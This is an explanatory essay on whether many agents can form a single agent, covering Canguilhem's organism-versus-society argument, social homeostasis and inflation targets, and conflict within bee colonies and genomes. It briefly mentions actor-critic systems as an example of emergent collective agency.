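# Can agents with conflicting goals form a single agent? Goal unity in organisms, societies and group minds

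## What it means for many agents to make one

Cells make up animals, bees make up colonies, and people make up firms and states. In each case the parts act on their own account and can work against one another. Cancer cells multiply at the body's expense, worker honeybees eat the eggs of other workers, and managers fight over what their company should do next. Biologists and philosophers disagree about when such a collection is a further agent in its own right, and about how far its parts must agree on goals for it to be one. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because engineers, evolutionary biologists and philosophers of mind use the words "goal", "agent" and "unity" in different ways.

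### Agents, goals and setpoints

An agent is a system that represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and acts on its surroundings accordingly (List, 2021, *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*). Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and walks to the kitchen meets all three conditions. In List's view, animals, robots and organised groups such as firms and courts can meet them too, because the conditions don't mention a brain or a body.

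The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test for agency that doesn't require looking inside the system. A thing is an agent if treating it as one yields many useful predictions of its behaviour. A volcano fails the test because physics predicts its behaviour better. For Dennett, this predictive success is what makes something an agent, whereas List treats it only as good evidence that the three conditions hold. The difference matters for groups because their behaviour is often easy to predict even though their inner workings are often obscure.

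The simplest example of a goal is the setting on a thermostat. A thermostat set to 20 °C measures the room's temperature and turns on the heating if it is below 20 °C. That temperature is its setpoint, the value or state that a regulating system works to restore. In control theory, a goal can be just a setpoint. The biologist Michael Levin uses the word in the same way in *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), where a system has a goal if it keeps acting to bring the current state closer to a setpoint despite disturbances. A system can have a goal in this sense without awareness, as a thermostat does. Whether a thermostat is also an agent depends on how strictly we define "represents".

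Living bodies do something similar with their temperature, their blood sugar and much else. In 1926 the physiologist Walter Cannon coined the term homeostasis for the way they actively keep internal states near their setpoints despite disturbance. Body temperature has a setpoint of about 37 °C, but Kuang and Naik (2026), in *How should we teach homeostasis?*, warn against thinking of it as fixed at that value. The temperature fluctuates around the setpoint, and the setpoint itself can move. When a fever raises the setpoint, a patient shivers under a blanket although already warm. A marathon runner who is just as hot sweats, because the runner's setpoint hasn't changed.

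In the textbook account of body temperature, a control centre in the brain stores a setpoint and directs the response. Imeri (2017), in *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system*, describes how he taught this account to medical students until he came across a rival. In the rival account, the body has several independent loops, each with its own sensors, response and threshold. Responses that use little energy, such as narrowing the blood vessels, start after a small change in temperature, while those that use more, such as shivering, start only after a larger one. No part of the body stores the figure of 37 °C or compares anything with it. Imeri compares this to a cane stuck loosely in the ground with ropes pulling it in different directions, which comes to rest where the pulls balance.

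If the rival account is correct, it is unclear whose goal 37 °C is. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that reliably reaching an endpoint is not enough for having a goal, since a marble in a bowl always rolls to the bottom. He thinks the most promising test for a real goal is whether an inner state represents the endpoint and helps to bring it about. The representation need not be conscious. By this test, each of the body's loops might have a temperature goal while the body as a whole has none. *Linking the Extended Autonomic System with the Homeostat Theory* (2024) is more sceptical. It treats the body's supposed thermostats as metaphors and notes that systems biologists see homeostasis more as an outcome than as a goal. So even within a single animal, it can be unclear whether a goal belongs to the whole or to its parts.

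Evolutionary biologists use the word in another way. When they write that worker bees eat one another's eggs because they want the queen's offspring reared instead, they mean that natural selection favoured egg-eating because it had that effect. Okasha says outright that the bee does not really want anything. Of all these uses, only conscious purpose requires awareness.

### Four senses of goal unity

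Being an agent at all seems to require some consistency among goals. Okasha identifies two components in the unity of a human agent: the person's goals do not plainly contradict each other, and the person's actions tend to further them. Small lapses are normal, but if they are too many or too great, nobody can say what the person is trying to do. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea argues that a system becomes more of an agent as it acquires better mechanisms for keeping its representations consistent and its behaviour directed to one purpose.

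Goal unity is the degree to which a whole has one consistent set of goals. For a group, the phrase is ambiguous because it can refer to what the members want, what happens to them, the group's aims, or the group's conduct.

| Sense | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Shared aims | The members themselves want the same outcome |
| Shared stakes | The members gain or lose together, whatever they want or represent |
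| Consistent group aims | The goals attributed to the group do not contradict one another, even if the members' goals do |
| Goal-directed group behaviour | Treating the group as pursuing a goal predicts its conduct well |

A crowd can have shared aims without shared stakes or a way of choosing aims as a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells a case from the philosopher John Searle, in which it starts to rain in a park and everyone runs to the one shelter in the middle. Suppose we add to Searle's case that each person wants everybody to get there dry. They now all want the same outcome, but their stakes are still separate, because a stranger who slips and gets soaked leaves the others no wetter. The crowd also has no way of settling on aims together, and each runner's own wish for shelter fully explains what happens.

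Searle contrasts these people with dancers who make exactly the same movements as part of a performance. A film of the two scenes would look the same, but only the dancers are acting together. Searle concludes that the difference lies in their intentions. The difference would also show if the rain stopped, because the picnickers would turn back and the dancers would carry on. A test of unity based only on behaviour therefore has to include what people would do in circumstances that never arose.

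Genes can share interests without wanting anything. If every gene in an animal can reach the next generation only through that animal's offspring, whatever helps the animal reproduce helps them all, and in Okasha's terms their evolutionary interests are identical. Okasha also gives examples of conflicting interests within one body. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome with genes that stop the fly from producing any sperm with a Y chromosome. The trait evolved because it benefits the X chromosome, even though it harms the fly by greatly reducing its sperm count. Another example is an ant infected with a liver fluke. It forages normally by day, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it, which kills the ant but lets the fluke complete its life cycle.

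The genes of a healthy fly at least build something that behaves as if it had a goal. Agents can also share stakes without being unified in any other way. Households below a cracked dam that none of them has heard of all stand to lose everything together, but they may have no common wish, policy or joint conduct.

A group can have consistent aims even when its members agree on very little. Legislators from rival parties may pass a law together even though each side finds the other's reasons unacceptable. Members may also be indifferent to the group's aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a graduate student in physics whose funding exists because the United States wants to win the space race against the Soviet Union. The student teaches engineers and works on rockets, but thinks about the mortgage and does not care who wins. The country's aim may still be coherent.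 However, a coherent set of aims does not guarantee action. Opposing factions of a political party can agree on a consistent platform and then do nothing to carry it out.

The remaining way to identify a group as a single agent is by its conduct. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) ascribe agency to a group when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behavior. They explicitly allow members to have different objectives, as in a market of buyers and sellers, or insects and the plants they pollinate. Buyers want low prices and sellers want high ones, but treating the market as a single agent may still help an observer predict what it does.

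Their more exact example is the actor-critic system from machine learning, which has two components. The critic predicts how much reward an action will earn, and the actor chooses the action that the critic rates highest. The critic is scored on the accuracy of its predictions, and the actor on the predicted reward. Neither component maximises the actual reward, yet the pair behaves like a single agent that does. The two do not share stakes, since a critic that correctly predicts a poor result scores well while the actor scores badly. Jørgensen and colleagues study such cases because simple AI systems might combine by accident into a larger agent with goals that none of them has individually.

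### Conflicts of goals and conflicts of actions

Suppose two people intend to paint a house together, but one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple. The philosopher Michael Bratman uses this case to argue that people who share an intention must also intend their plans to fit together. The case also shows that people who share a goal can still act in conflicting ways, provided each painter would be content with either colour. Only their plans then conflict, and they could settle the matter by tossing a coin. If each painter cares about the colour itself, their goals conflict too. A coin toss would not reconcile the rival legislators, because their goals remain opposed even though their actions fit together on the day of the vote.

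How smoothly the parts work together is weak evidence of whether their goals agree. Sweating and shivering, for example, push body temperature in opposite directions, but a body needs both to keep it steady.

### Organism, group agent and group mind

The claim that many agents make one may mean that they form an organism, a group agent or a group mind. Unity that is enough for one of these may not be enough for the others.

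Many biologists decide whether something is an organism by looking at cooperation and conflict. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) describes how independent living things joined to form new individuals, as cells did in the first animals and insects did in colonies, and argues that this could proceed stably only if something held conflict inside the new individual in check. A superorganism is a colony or society regarded as an organism whose parts are themselves organisms. *Human societal development* (2023) describes the bees in a hive as the mobile equivalent of cells. The sociologist Herbert Spencer extended the comparison to human society in the nineteenth century, and since the mid-1990s some scientists have suggested that humanity is on its way to becoming such an individual. Shared stakes matter most for counting as an organism, and shared aims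 cannot be necessary because cells and genes may have no aims.

A group agent is a group that is itself an agent, with goals and judgements that are not simply those of its members. List counts firms, universities and states, but not pedestrians on a street, workers on strike or villagers who cooperate on some public good. The strikers and villagers coordinate and may share intentions, but the agents are still the individuals. List calls a group an agent even if its members are in lasting power struggles over what it should do, as long as nobody can explain its overall behaviour without treating it as one. A firm can meet that standard and still be a poor example of an organism, since its employees have families of their own and can resign. Conversely, an oak is clearly an organism, but biologists argue over whether plants have anything like beliefs or goals.

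A group mind is a group with mental states of its own, and what that requires depends on what one takes a mind to be. For the philosopher Philip Pettit, a group has a mind if it forms and drops its judgements in line with the evidence and acts on them rationally. By that standard, any well-run group agent would have one. The philosopher Hans Bernhard Schmid also requires a point of view, which he argues a group can have only if its members have a special kind of awareness of themselves as "us". A still stricter definition would require the group itself to be conscious. List treats agency and consciousness as separate questions, and none of his three conditions mentions experience, so a company could decide, plan and bear responsibility without being conscious.

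Philosophers and biologists have taken four positions on goal unity. Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher of medicine, held that an organism has a goal of its own but a society does not. *Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* summarises the view of the evolutionary biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann that a living group is more of an organism the more its parts cooperate and the less they conflict. Levin holds that goals grow in scale as parts become connected, so cells together can pursue a goal that no single cell has, such as a particular limb length. List and Pettit argue that a group whose members disagree can still have coherent aims if it makes decisions by suitable rules.

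## The view that organisms have a goal of their own and societies do not

In *The Problem of Regulation in the Organism and in Society*, a 1955 lecture published in English in 2012, Canguilhem asked whether comparing a society to an organism is ever more than a metaphor. People have long drawn the comparison in both directions. The Greek thinker Alcmaeon of Croton explained disease as sedition within the body, and the nineteenth-century biologist Ernst Haeckel called the body a "Republic of Cells". Political writers took the word "crisis" from medicine, where it meant the turning point of an illness. Canguilhem was wary of the comparison because people who regard a society as an organism soon start to talk about curing it, which presupposes that somebody knows what a healthy society is like.

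### Canguilhem's argument

Canguilhem's argument starts with illness. Doctors may disagree about what is wrong with a patient and which drug to give, but nobody disputes that the treatment should restore a healthy organism of the same species, with a liver that secretes bile and eyes that see well enough. In society, by contrast, Canguilhem found that people of good will readily agree that child labour, alcoholism and arbitrary policing are evils but disagree about reform, and one person's remedy looks to another worse than the original ill. The English writer G. K. Chesterton had drawn the same contrast in *What's Wrong with the World* (1910), but without explaining it.

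Canguilhem's explanation is that an organism contains its own standard. It shows what it ought to be simply by living, so there is "no difference between its existence and its ideal". Regulation makes this possible. An organism can live only as a whole, and it has special systems for staying whole, chiefly the nervous system and the glands that release hormones. A warm-blooded animal uses them to keep its temperature steady when the weather changes. Embryos supplied further evidence, since half an egg, or two eggs joined together, can develop into one complete individual of the normal form, as if the whole commanded the parts. The physiologist Claude Bernard, on whose work Canguilhem drew, had put the idea more strongly in 1878. *A Biological Perspective on Purpose* quotes him as writing that all the vital mechanisms have a single goal, to keep conditions inside the body uniform.

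A society is organised too, but Canguilhem denied that this makes it an organism. People arrange a society much as they arrange a machine, and he found nothing built into it to keep it whole. He concluded that "a society has no proper purpose; a society is a means". No society exists without rules, but somebody has to add them, and they are always precarious.

Canguilhem then drew the bolder conclusions that the normal condition of a society might be disorder and crisis, that justice has to come from outside the society's own institutions, and that the need societies periodically feel for a hero is a sign that they cannot regulate themselves. The point about heroes is weak. A person with a burst appendix needs a surgeon, but that doesn't show that human bodies lack self-regulation. Canguilhem acknowledged that there is no proof in these matters.

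### Cannon's social homeostasis

He was arguing against the physiologist Walter Cannon. Cannon (1932), in *Relations of biological and social homeostasis*, the epilogue to his book *The Wisdom of the Body*, looked for homeostasis in society. He started from the principle that if a complex system stays fairly constant, something in it must be acting, or ready to act, to keep it constant. His examples were political. A display of conservatism provokes a radical revolt, and a return to conservatism follows. Lax government brings reformers to power, but people soon tire of the reformers' strictness and want release. Writing a year before Hitler took power in Germany, Cannon thought that corrective forces nearly always check a strong national tendency before it ends in disaster.

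Canguilhem called the epilogue the weakest part of the book and made two objections. The first was that conservatives and reformers alternate in this way only under a parliamentary system, which some societies invented to channel discontent and which is not inherent in social life. The second came from the philosopher Henri Bergson, who accepted that societies swing between opposite tendencies but compared them to a pendulum with a memory, because a country that returns to conservatism after a revolution is not the same as it was before.

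Another problem with Cannon's principle is that a system can stay constant without anything working to keep it so, like Okasha's marble in its bowl. Regular swings do not show that a system has a setpoint in the middle either. The numbers of foxes and rabbits can rise and fall in turn for decades although nothing regulates them towards an average. To show that a society has a setpoint, one would have to find something that registers departures from it and acts to reverse them. Cannon did, however, describe the stabilising processes he saw as crude and the society of his day as still "unstabilized".

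### Wiener, Spencer and Powers

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, disagreed with Cannon. In *Cybernetics*, he called the extreme lack of efficient homeostasis one of the most surprising facts about the body politic. He rejected the belief that free competition keeps an economy stable, arguing that a market is a game in the sense of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's mathematical theory. With two players, there is often a definite line of play to follow under the theory. With many players, people form coalitions and betray them, and no arrangement lasts. If the players tire of this and agree to live in peace, the biggest prize goes to whoever breaks the agreement at the right moment.

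However, Wiener was talking about large societies. He thought small, close-knit communities have considerable homeostasis, because people who keep cheating their neighbours meet disapproval everywhere and eventually have to leave. In a large society, the powerful can shelter behind wealth, privacy and libel law, and they also own the newspapers and radio stations. He considered media ownership the most damaging of these advantages, because he thought any organism holds together by acquiring and passing on information. So for Wiener, the difference between an organism and a society is one of degree and depends on size and communication. If he was right about villages, Canguilhem's claim that there is no self-regulation in society is false. Calling village customs a human invention would not make the claim true, because customs can develop without anyone designing them.

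Herbert Spencer reached a conclusion like Canguilhem's from the opposite premise. One chapter of his *Principles of Sociology* is titled "A Society Is an Organism". He argued that societies, like organisms, grow, and that their parts specialise and come to depend on each other. Ironworkers have to stop when the miners send no ore, much as the heart stops soon after the lungs do. But he saw a great difference in where feeling is found. In the higher animals it is concentrated in the nervous system, and he thought that the rest of the body exists for the nervous system's benefit, whereas in a society every member can be happy or miserable. Since there is "no social sensorium", meaning no separate seat of feeling, he concluded that a society exists for its members and that its welfare apart from theirs is not worth pursuing.

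This argument is about whose welfare counts, and it leaves open whether a society has a goal, because a state could pursue a target for years without benefiting its citizens. Spencer also saw organisms as much less unified than Canguilhem did. Elwick writes in *Herbert Spencer and the Disunity of the Social Organism* that Spencer often portrayed the body as a political assembly in which each part acts in its own interest. Spencer had learned about invertebrates that naturalists of the 1840s and 1850s regarded as compounds of partly independent parts.

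The most sweeping denial that societies have goals of their own came from William Powers, the originator of perceptual control theory, which explains behaviour as the effort to keep what one perceives close to an inner reference level. He discussed society in a 1980 essay, "CT Psychology and Social Organizations", later included in *Living Control Systems II*. *Selection of Organization at the Social Level* (Heylighen and Campbell, 1995) summarises his position. Control requires a reference level, a sensor, a comparator that detects the gap between the reference level and what is sensed, and an effector that acts to close that gap. Powers accepted that social systems exist, but held that none of them has a unified goal or common perceptions. In his view, people try to influence each other, but the highest level of control is the one that governs an individual's actions.

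If that is right, something else has to explain why societies are orderly. Taylor (1997), in *Structures of Autonomous Perceptual Control Systems*, used Powers's theory to suggest an answer. A farmer grows food to get money, and a shopper spends money to get food. Neither perceives the other, yet each makes the other's aim easier to achieve, and if the farmer left to work in a car factory, the shopper would be worse off. Taylor thought that such side-effects hold society together. On this account an orderly society needs no goal of its own, which is a better reply to Cannon than either of Canguilhem's. Yet Powers's theory does not obviously rule out control by groups. By 2005, according to IAPCT's *Related Articles*, a page from the association of perceptual control theorists, Taylor was arguing that organisations can be complete control systems.

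### Three claims and an inflation target

Canguilhem's argument combines three claims: that societies have no setpoints, that people dispute what the setpoints should be, and that people impose them by design. These claims support each other less well than he supposed. If people impose a setpoint on a society, the society has one. And people can dispute what a setpoint should be whether or not the society already has one.

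A central bank's inflation target is a good test because it is a numerical social setpoint. The United Kingdom's government sets the target at 2 per cent a year. The national statistics office measures prices, and a committee of nine at the Bank of England compares the outlook for inflation with the target and adjusts the interest rate. A higher rate makes borrowing more expensive, so households and firms spend less and prices rise more slowly. Inflation reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022. The committee had raised the rate to 5.25 per cent by August 2023, and inflation was back at 2 per cent in May 2024. Falling energy prices caused much of the decline, so this episode alone doesn't prove that the system regulates inflation well, but the system does have the form of a regulator.

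So the claim that societies have no setpoints is false, at least in the control engineer's sense. The arrangement has every component Powers required, and its setpoint is clearer than that of body temperature on the rival account Imeri described. Powers could reply that the control still belongs to the nine committee members, since only they perceive, compare and act, but the target does not depend on what they personally want. A member who would prefer 3 per cent has a duty to aim for 2, and the figure stays in force when members retire.

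A weaker form of the claim survives, on which societies have setpoints but no overall goal to which those setpoints are subordinate. A thermostat gives a house a setpoint for temperature, but the house as a whole still has no goal. An animal's temperature control serves its survival, and when blood loss threatens its life, its body cuts back other functions. Nothing comparable settles how much unemployment a country should accept in exchange for stable prices. Britain, for example, has an inflation target but no agreed ranking of stable prices against everything else its people care about.

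People do dispute the setpoints. In 2003 the British government replaced a target of 2.5 per cent on one price index with 2 per cent on another, and in 2010 the economist Olivier Blanchard and two colleagues at the International Monetary Fund asked whether 4 per cent might be better than 2. But the dispute doesn't stop the bank from pursuing the target, just as someone can follow a diet while doubting its point. Once the target is in place, much of the argument takes the form that Canguilhem thought typical of medicine. In 2022 economists disagreed about why prices were rising and how fast to raise interest rates, but hardly anyone disputed that inflation should come down. A society can evidently settle on an aim, though perhaps only one at a time.

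The target is also designed. An Act of Parliament of 1998 requires the Treasury to specify it and leaves the choice of interest rate to the bank. A later government could change the number, and a later parliament could repeal the Act, so the word "precarious" fits. However, a designed setpoint is still a setpoint, as any thermostat shows. Its origin matters for deciding whose goal it is. A householder sets a thermostat to get a warm room, and one could likewise say that the inflation target exists because voters and politicians want stable prices. The bank would then be their tool, as Canguilhem would expect. But unlike a householder, who is not part of the thermostat, the people who set the inflation target belong to the society it regulates, so it is misleading to describe such regulation as coming from outside.

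### Heylighen's reply

The systems theorist Francis Heylighen disputes the idea that a society resembles a tool. *The Global Superorganism* (Heylighen, 2007) starts from autopoiesis, or self-production, which the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed as the mark of life. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that keeps producing its own components, as a cell constantly rebuilds its molecules. A society, unlike a tool such as a hammer, also produces its own components, because people and artefacts each produce more of their own kind with the other's help.

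Maturana and Varela would have kept the concept of autopoiesis for biological organisms, and they required an autopoietic system to make its own boundary. Heylighen relaxes this requirement, pointing out that a hermit crab is alive even though it uses a shell it did not make. But he accepts that a self-producing system must not depend on components organised elsewhere. Since every country imports people, goods and knowledge, he concludes that only global society is properly autopoietic. His reply to Canguilhem is therefore less direct than it looks, because Canguilhem's argument was about particular human societies, which he expressly distinguished from the human species. Self-production is also different from having a goal. The trees of a forest produce seeds that grow into more trees, but it would take further argument to show that the forest has a goal.

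Heylighen makes such an argument for the economy, in Powers's own terms. A control system does not need a separate controller. When a commodity becomes scarce, its price rises, producers make more of it, and the price falls again. On his account, the market's goal is to satisfy demand, the price reflects the gap between demand and supply, and extra production closes that gap. Consumers together set the reference level and producers together act on it, so control is spread over the whole economy.

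This contradicts Wiener, though the two had different markets in mind. A single grain farmer cannot move the price of wheat, so Heylighen's description is reasonable for a crop like that. Wiener's traders are few or cunning enough to form cartels and break them. A more serious problem is that demand, in the economist's sense, counts only the wants that people can pay for. In a famine, a market can satisfy demand completely while people without money starve. So if the market has a goal, that goal is a poor candidate for the society's goal. By Okasha's test, the market may not have a goal at all. It could be more like Imeri's cane held up by ropes, because it is hard to find anything inside the market that represents the balance it tends to reach.

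Heylighen also argues, more modestly, that the issue is less whether society is strictly a superorganism than how useful it is to model it as one. He borrows the term "collective stance" for viewing a collective as if it were an individual. This resembles Dennett's test for agency, and a critic like Canguilhem could accept it, because a useful model of a society need not reveal any purpose in it. The stance should be judged by its predictions. Heylighen's 2007 predictions for the coming decades included an automated distribution network, an immune system for computers and a global consensus about values and standards. A consensus on values would count most against Canguilhem, since it would settle what he thought societies could not settle, but nearly twenty years later there is little sign of it.

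Heylighen concedes that human society is probably less like an animal than like a sponge or a slime mould, whose cells can survive alone as well as together. Humans are "genetically ambivalent" about living in societies, and they continue to compete with each other inside them. His *The Social Superorganism and its Global Brain*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, describes people as much more independent than ants or cells. In 1995 he and Campbell had drawn a stronger conclusion from the same facts, arguing against calling society a superorganism because the term implies far more integration than exists. They also rejected Powers's denial of social control, because law, markets and morality push people towards acting for the good of the group.

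The comparison with sponges and slime moulds is more damaging to the idea of a social goal than Heylighen suggests. Spencer, who had used both examples, described how the separate cells of a slime mould swarm together into a single mass that creeps over decaying matter. He also quoted the biologist Thomas Huxley's picture of a sponge as an underwater city whose inhabitants each take their food from the passing water. Spencer judged that the cells of a sponge are very little subordinated to the whole. But sponges are also a problem for Canguilhem, who drew a sharp line between organisms and societies, because they fall somewhere near the middle. Biologists count them as animals, yet they have no nervous system or hormone glands, which he said keep an organism whole.

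### How settled is an organism's norm?

The other half of Canguilhem's contrast is that nobody disputes what a healthy organism is. His examples, the liver and the eye, are easy cases, but people do dispute what counts as healthy in old age. The standard for a woman of eighty might be a typical body of eighty or the body she had at thirty, and the choice affects what doctors should treat. Doctors operate on cataracts, which are very common in old age, but nobody treats grey hair as a disease. The World Health Organization planned to include "old age" in the latest edition of its classification of diseases, then dropped the term after protests.

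Reproduction raises a different difficulty, because it can conflict with survival. A Pacific salmon stops eating on its way upriver, its body breaks down, and it dies soon after spawning. Every one of these fish fails if the norm of an organism is to maintain itself, as Canguilhem's talk of staying whole implies, but succeeds if the norm is to leave offspring. Heylighen names survival and reproduction together as an organism's overall goal, but the salmon cannot do both. Human medicine faces a similar problem. One woman asks a doctor to prevent pregnancy, while another asks for help to conceive at an age when few women can. In both cases the doctor is guided by the patient's wishes rather than the normal working of the ovaries, and those wishes are not part of the norm that Canguilhem found in the organism itself.

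Fever is a weaker objection to his argument. It raises the body's temperature setpoint, so a doctor who brings the temperature down is working against the patient's own regulation. Doctors disagree about whether to do this when a fever is moderate, since the heat may help fight the infection. But both sides want the patient to recover, and they disagree about the means, which Canguilhem allowed for. Fever does show that the norm must be something more general than a list of setpoints, something the setpoints serve, such as health. In the cases of ageing and reproduction, people dispute what health means.

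Canguilhem's wider philosophy offers a possible answer in his notion of biological normativity, according to which each organism has an inherent capacity to establish what is normal for it (Kadio, 2024). An eighty-year-old would then have her own norm, as would someone who lives well with one kidney. This fits ageing better than the lecture's standard of a healthy organism of the same species, but it makes a patient's norm harder for a doctor to infer from other bodies. It also weakens the contrast with societies, which establish norms for themselves too, though their members argue more about them.

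People argue more about what a society is for than about what a body is for because the members of a society, unlike cells, can form opinions on the question. Liver cells would have no such dispute even if they were working against each other. A tumour grows, and some genes spread by ruining a male fly's sperm, without any disagreement about what health is. The lack of dispute about what a body is for is therefore poor evidence that its parts all work towards the same end.

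## The view that an organism is a population with little conflict left

Evolutionary biologists look for conflict in what the parts of a living thing do and in which parts leave descendants. David Queller and Joan Strassmann based a definition of the organism on this approach in *Beyond society* (2009). They start from the fact that every organism originated as a group of simpler units. The first animals, for instance, were groups of cells, and the mitochondria that supply those cells with energy descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. Queller and Strassmann propose that such a group is an organism if its parts cooperate almost unanimously, with little conflict. Organismality is the degree to which a group meets this standard. Most familiar organisms also develop from a single cell, hold together physically and consist of close relatives, but the definition requires none of this.

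### Two axes

Queller and Strassmann rate cooperation and conflict separately. In *What is the meaning of 'one'?* (2009), a press release from Rice University, Strassmann explains that the opposite of high cooperation is the absence of cooperation, rather than conflict. The two ratings together give four kinds of group.

| | Little conflict | Much conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Much cooperation** | Organisms: a whale, a honeybee colony, a slime mould | Societies: a human city |
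| **Little cooperation** | Simple groups: a clone of aphids | Competitors: a lion and a gazelle |

The aphids show why one axis would not be enough. They are genetically identical, so they have nothing to fight over, but in most species they do little for each other either. A city, by contrast, needs a great deal of cooperation to keep running, but Queller and Strassmann call it "far too full of conflicts" to be an organism.

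Queller and Strassmann's less conventional organisms include the slime mould *Dictyostelium*. Its cells hunt bacteria separately in the soil until food runs out, then gather into a slug that crawls away and turns into a stalk with spores at the top. The cells in the stalk die. Because the slug forms from cells that lived apart, rather than developing from a single cell, its members need not be genetically identical. In *What is an organism?*, Queller and Strassmann even include mated anglerfish, in which the tiny male fuses to the body of an unrelated female.

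The ratings reflect the conflict that actually occurs, not the conflict one would expect from the members' genes, so a group can qualify as an organism by suppressing conflict. However, the axes have no units, and there is no obvious way to compare a fight between wasps with a lawsuit. The ratings also depend on which parts one considers. The whale's position, for example, reflects conflicts between its cells but not between its genes.

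### What keeps conflict low

An animal grows from one fertilised egg, so apart from new mutations all its cells carry the same genes. A liver cell leaves no descendants in the next generation, but the animal's eggs or sperm pass on copies of the same genes. Natural selection therefore does not favour liver cells that compete with the eggs or sperm.

Insect colonies are families, whose members share only some of their genes. Relatedness measures how likely two individuals are to share genes by descent. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 how it affects the evolution of helping. In *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms*, Strassmann and Queller (2007) write Hamilton's rule as *r*<sub>b</sub>*b* > *r*<sub>c</sub>*c*, where *b* is the benefit to some relatives, *c* is the cost to others, and each *r* is the helper's relatedness to those affected. Selection favours helping when the inequality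 holds. For example, a young female might be able to raise two offspring of her own or help her mother raise three more siblings. If she is related by 0.5 to both offspring and siblings, selection favours helping, because 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 is greater than 2 × 0.5 = 1.

According to *Multicellularity in animals*, insect colonies with sterile workers evolved only where a queen mated with one male and never again. Workers were then as closely related, on average, to their siblings as to their own offspring. The paper compares this with growth from a single cell, because both align a helper's interests with those of the individual it helps. The alignment is weaker in insects, whose relatedness to their siblings is 0.5, compared with 1 for cells descended from a single cell.

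Colonies also control their members. Any female honeybee larva could become a queen, but the workers feed most of them too little to develop into one. In *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees, queens are no bigger than workers and need no extra food, so the workers cannot control the larvae this way. Between 5 and 20 per cent of *Melipona* females develop into queens, far more than the colony can use, and the workers kill the surplus.

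Genes could compete even inside a single cell, so a separate restraint is needed for them. An animal has two copies of most genes, and normally each copy has an equal chance of getting into any egg or sperm. A gene then gains only if the animal reproduces more. Mitochondria usually come from one parent, which prevents two sets from competing in the same offspring.

### Why worker bees eat one another's eggs

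Worker honeybees cannot mate, but they have ovaries and can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males with no father. A worker's relatedness to a male is the chance that he shares, by descent, a gene picked at random from her. Her son receives half her genes, so her relatedness to him is 0.5. Her brother also has no father, so he can share only the half of her genes that came from the queen. He has a one-in-two chance of carrying any one of those, so her relatedness to him is 0.25.

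A worker's relatedness to her sisters' sons depends on whether the sisters share her father. Full sisters share all the genes they got from their father and, on average, half of those they got from the queen. A full sister therefore carries three-quarters of the worker's genes and passes on half of these, so the worker's relatedness to that sister's son is 0.375. A half-sister, who has a different father, carries only a quarter of the worker's genes, which makes the worker's relatedness to her son 0.125.

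Now suppose the queen has mated with *n* males, each of which fathered the same number of workers. Another worker is then a full sister with probability 1/*n*, so a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is:

0.375 × 1/*n* + 0.125 × (1 − 1/*n*) = 0.125 + 0.25/*n*

If the workers in a colony all have the same father, a worker's relatedness to another worker's son is 0.375, which is more than her relatedness of 0.25 to a brother. With two fathers the figures are equal, and with ten her average relatedness to other workers' sons falls to 0.15. With more than two fathers, a worker therefore passes on more genes if she destroys other workers' eggs and the colony rears the queen's sons instead. She would still gain most from sons of her own, so selection favours both laying eggs and eating those of other workers. Biologists call this egg-eating "worker policing".

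Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, so their workers should police each other's reproduction. In 1989 Ratnieks and Visscher reported experiments showing that they do. Ratnieks's lecture *Male Production* describes how the researchers placed queen-laid and worker-laid eggs in neighbouring cells of a comb and put the comb in another hive. An hour later, many of the worker-laid eggs were gone, but the queen-laid eggs remained. All 15 colonies tested discriminated against worker-laid eggs.

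Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, measured how often workers lay eggs in ordinary colonies. He chose four colonies whose queens had an uncommon form of an enzyme, so he could identify some eggs that the queen could not have laid. He also planted worker-laid eggs, about half of which disappeared within half an hour. After correcting for these losses, he estimated that workers lay about 7 per cent of the male eggs, though his data were consistent with 4 to 14 per cent. Only about one worker in 10,000 was laying. Fewer than one in 100 worker-laid eggs survive, so only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. Visscher concluded that "ongoing antagonistic interactions" maintain the colony's cooperation over reproduction. Whether this amounts to little conflict depends on whether one measures it by adult males, laying workers or eggs.

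Relatedness may not be the whole explanation. Hammond and Keller (2004) compared 50 species and found no evidence that policing was more common where queens mated more often. They suggested that workers busy laying eggs may harm the colony so much that policing is beneficial whatever the relatedness. Two years later, Wenseleers and Ratnieks published a comparison of 109 species that supported the relatedness theory. Workers policed in all seven species studied in which they were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. They policed in only seven of 34 other species. Workers' sons made up 0.14 per cent of males where the theory predicts policing and 14 per cent where workers are more closely related to one another's sons. Relatedness matters, but it can't explain the policing in those seven other species, which may occur because egg-laying by workers harms the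 colony.

The workers need not know anything about relatedness. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* reports an experiment with groups of ants kept without a queen. At first, at most 4 per cent of worker-laid eggs survived for a day. After nine weeks, 76.7 per cent survived in groups kept supplied with worker-laid eggs, compared with 24.0 per cent in groups given queen-laid eggs and 17.9 per cent in groups given none. The ants had apparently learned to accept a familiar kind of egg.

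### Selfish genes and the parliament of genes

Conflict persists inside ordinary animals too. Some genes bias inheritance in their own favor, like those on the fruit fly's X chromosome that stop the fly from making sperm with a Y. Ågren and Clark (2018), in *Selfish genetic elements*, define selfish elements as stretches of DNA that can increase their own transmission at the expense of other genes, even if the organism gains nothing or suffers. Larracuente, Gould and Dyer (2026), in *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements*, describe them as widespread across the tree of life, though biologists once thought of them as oddities.

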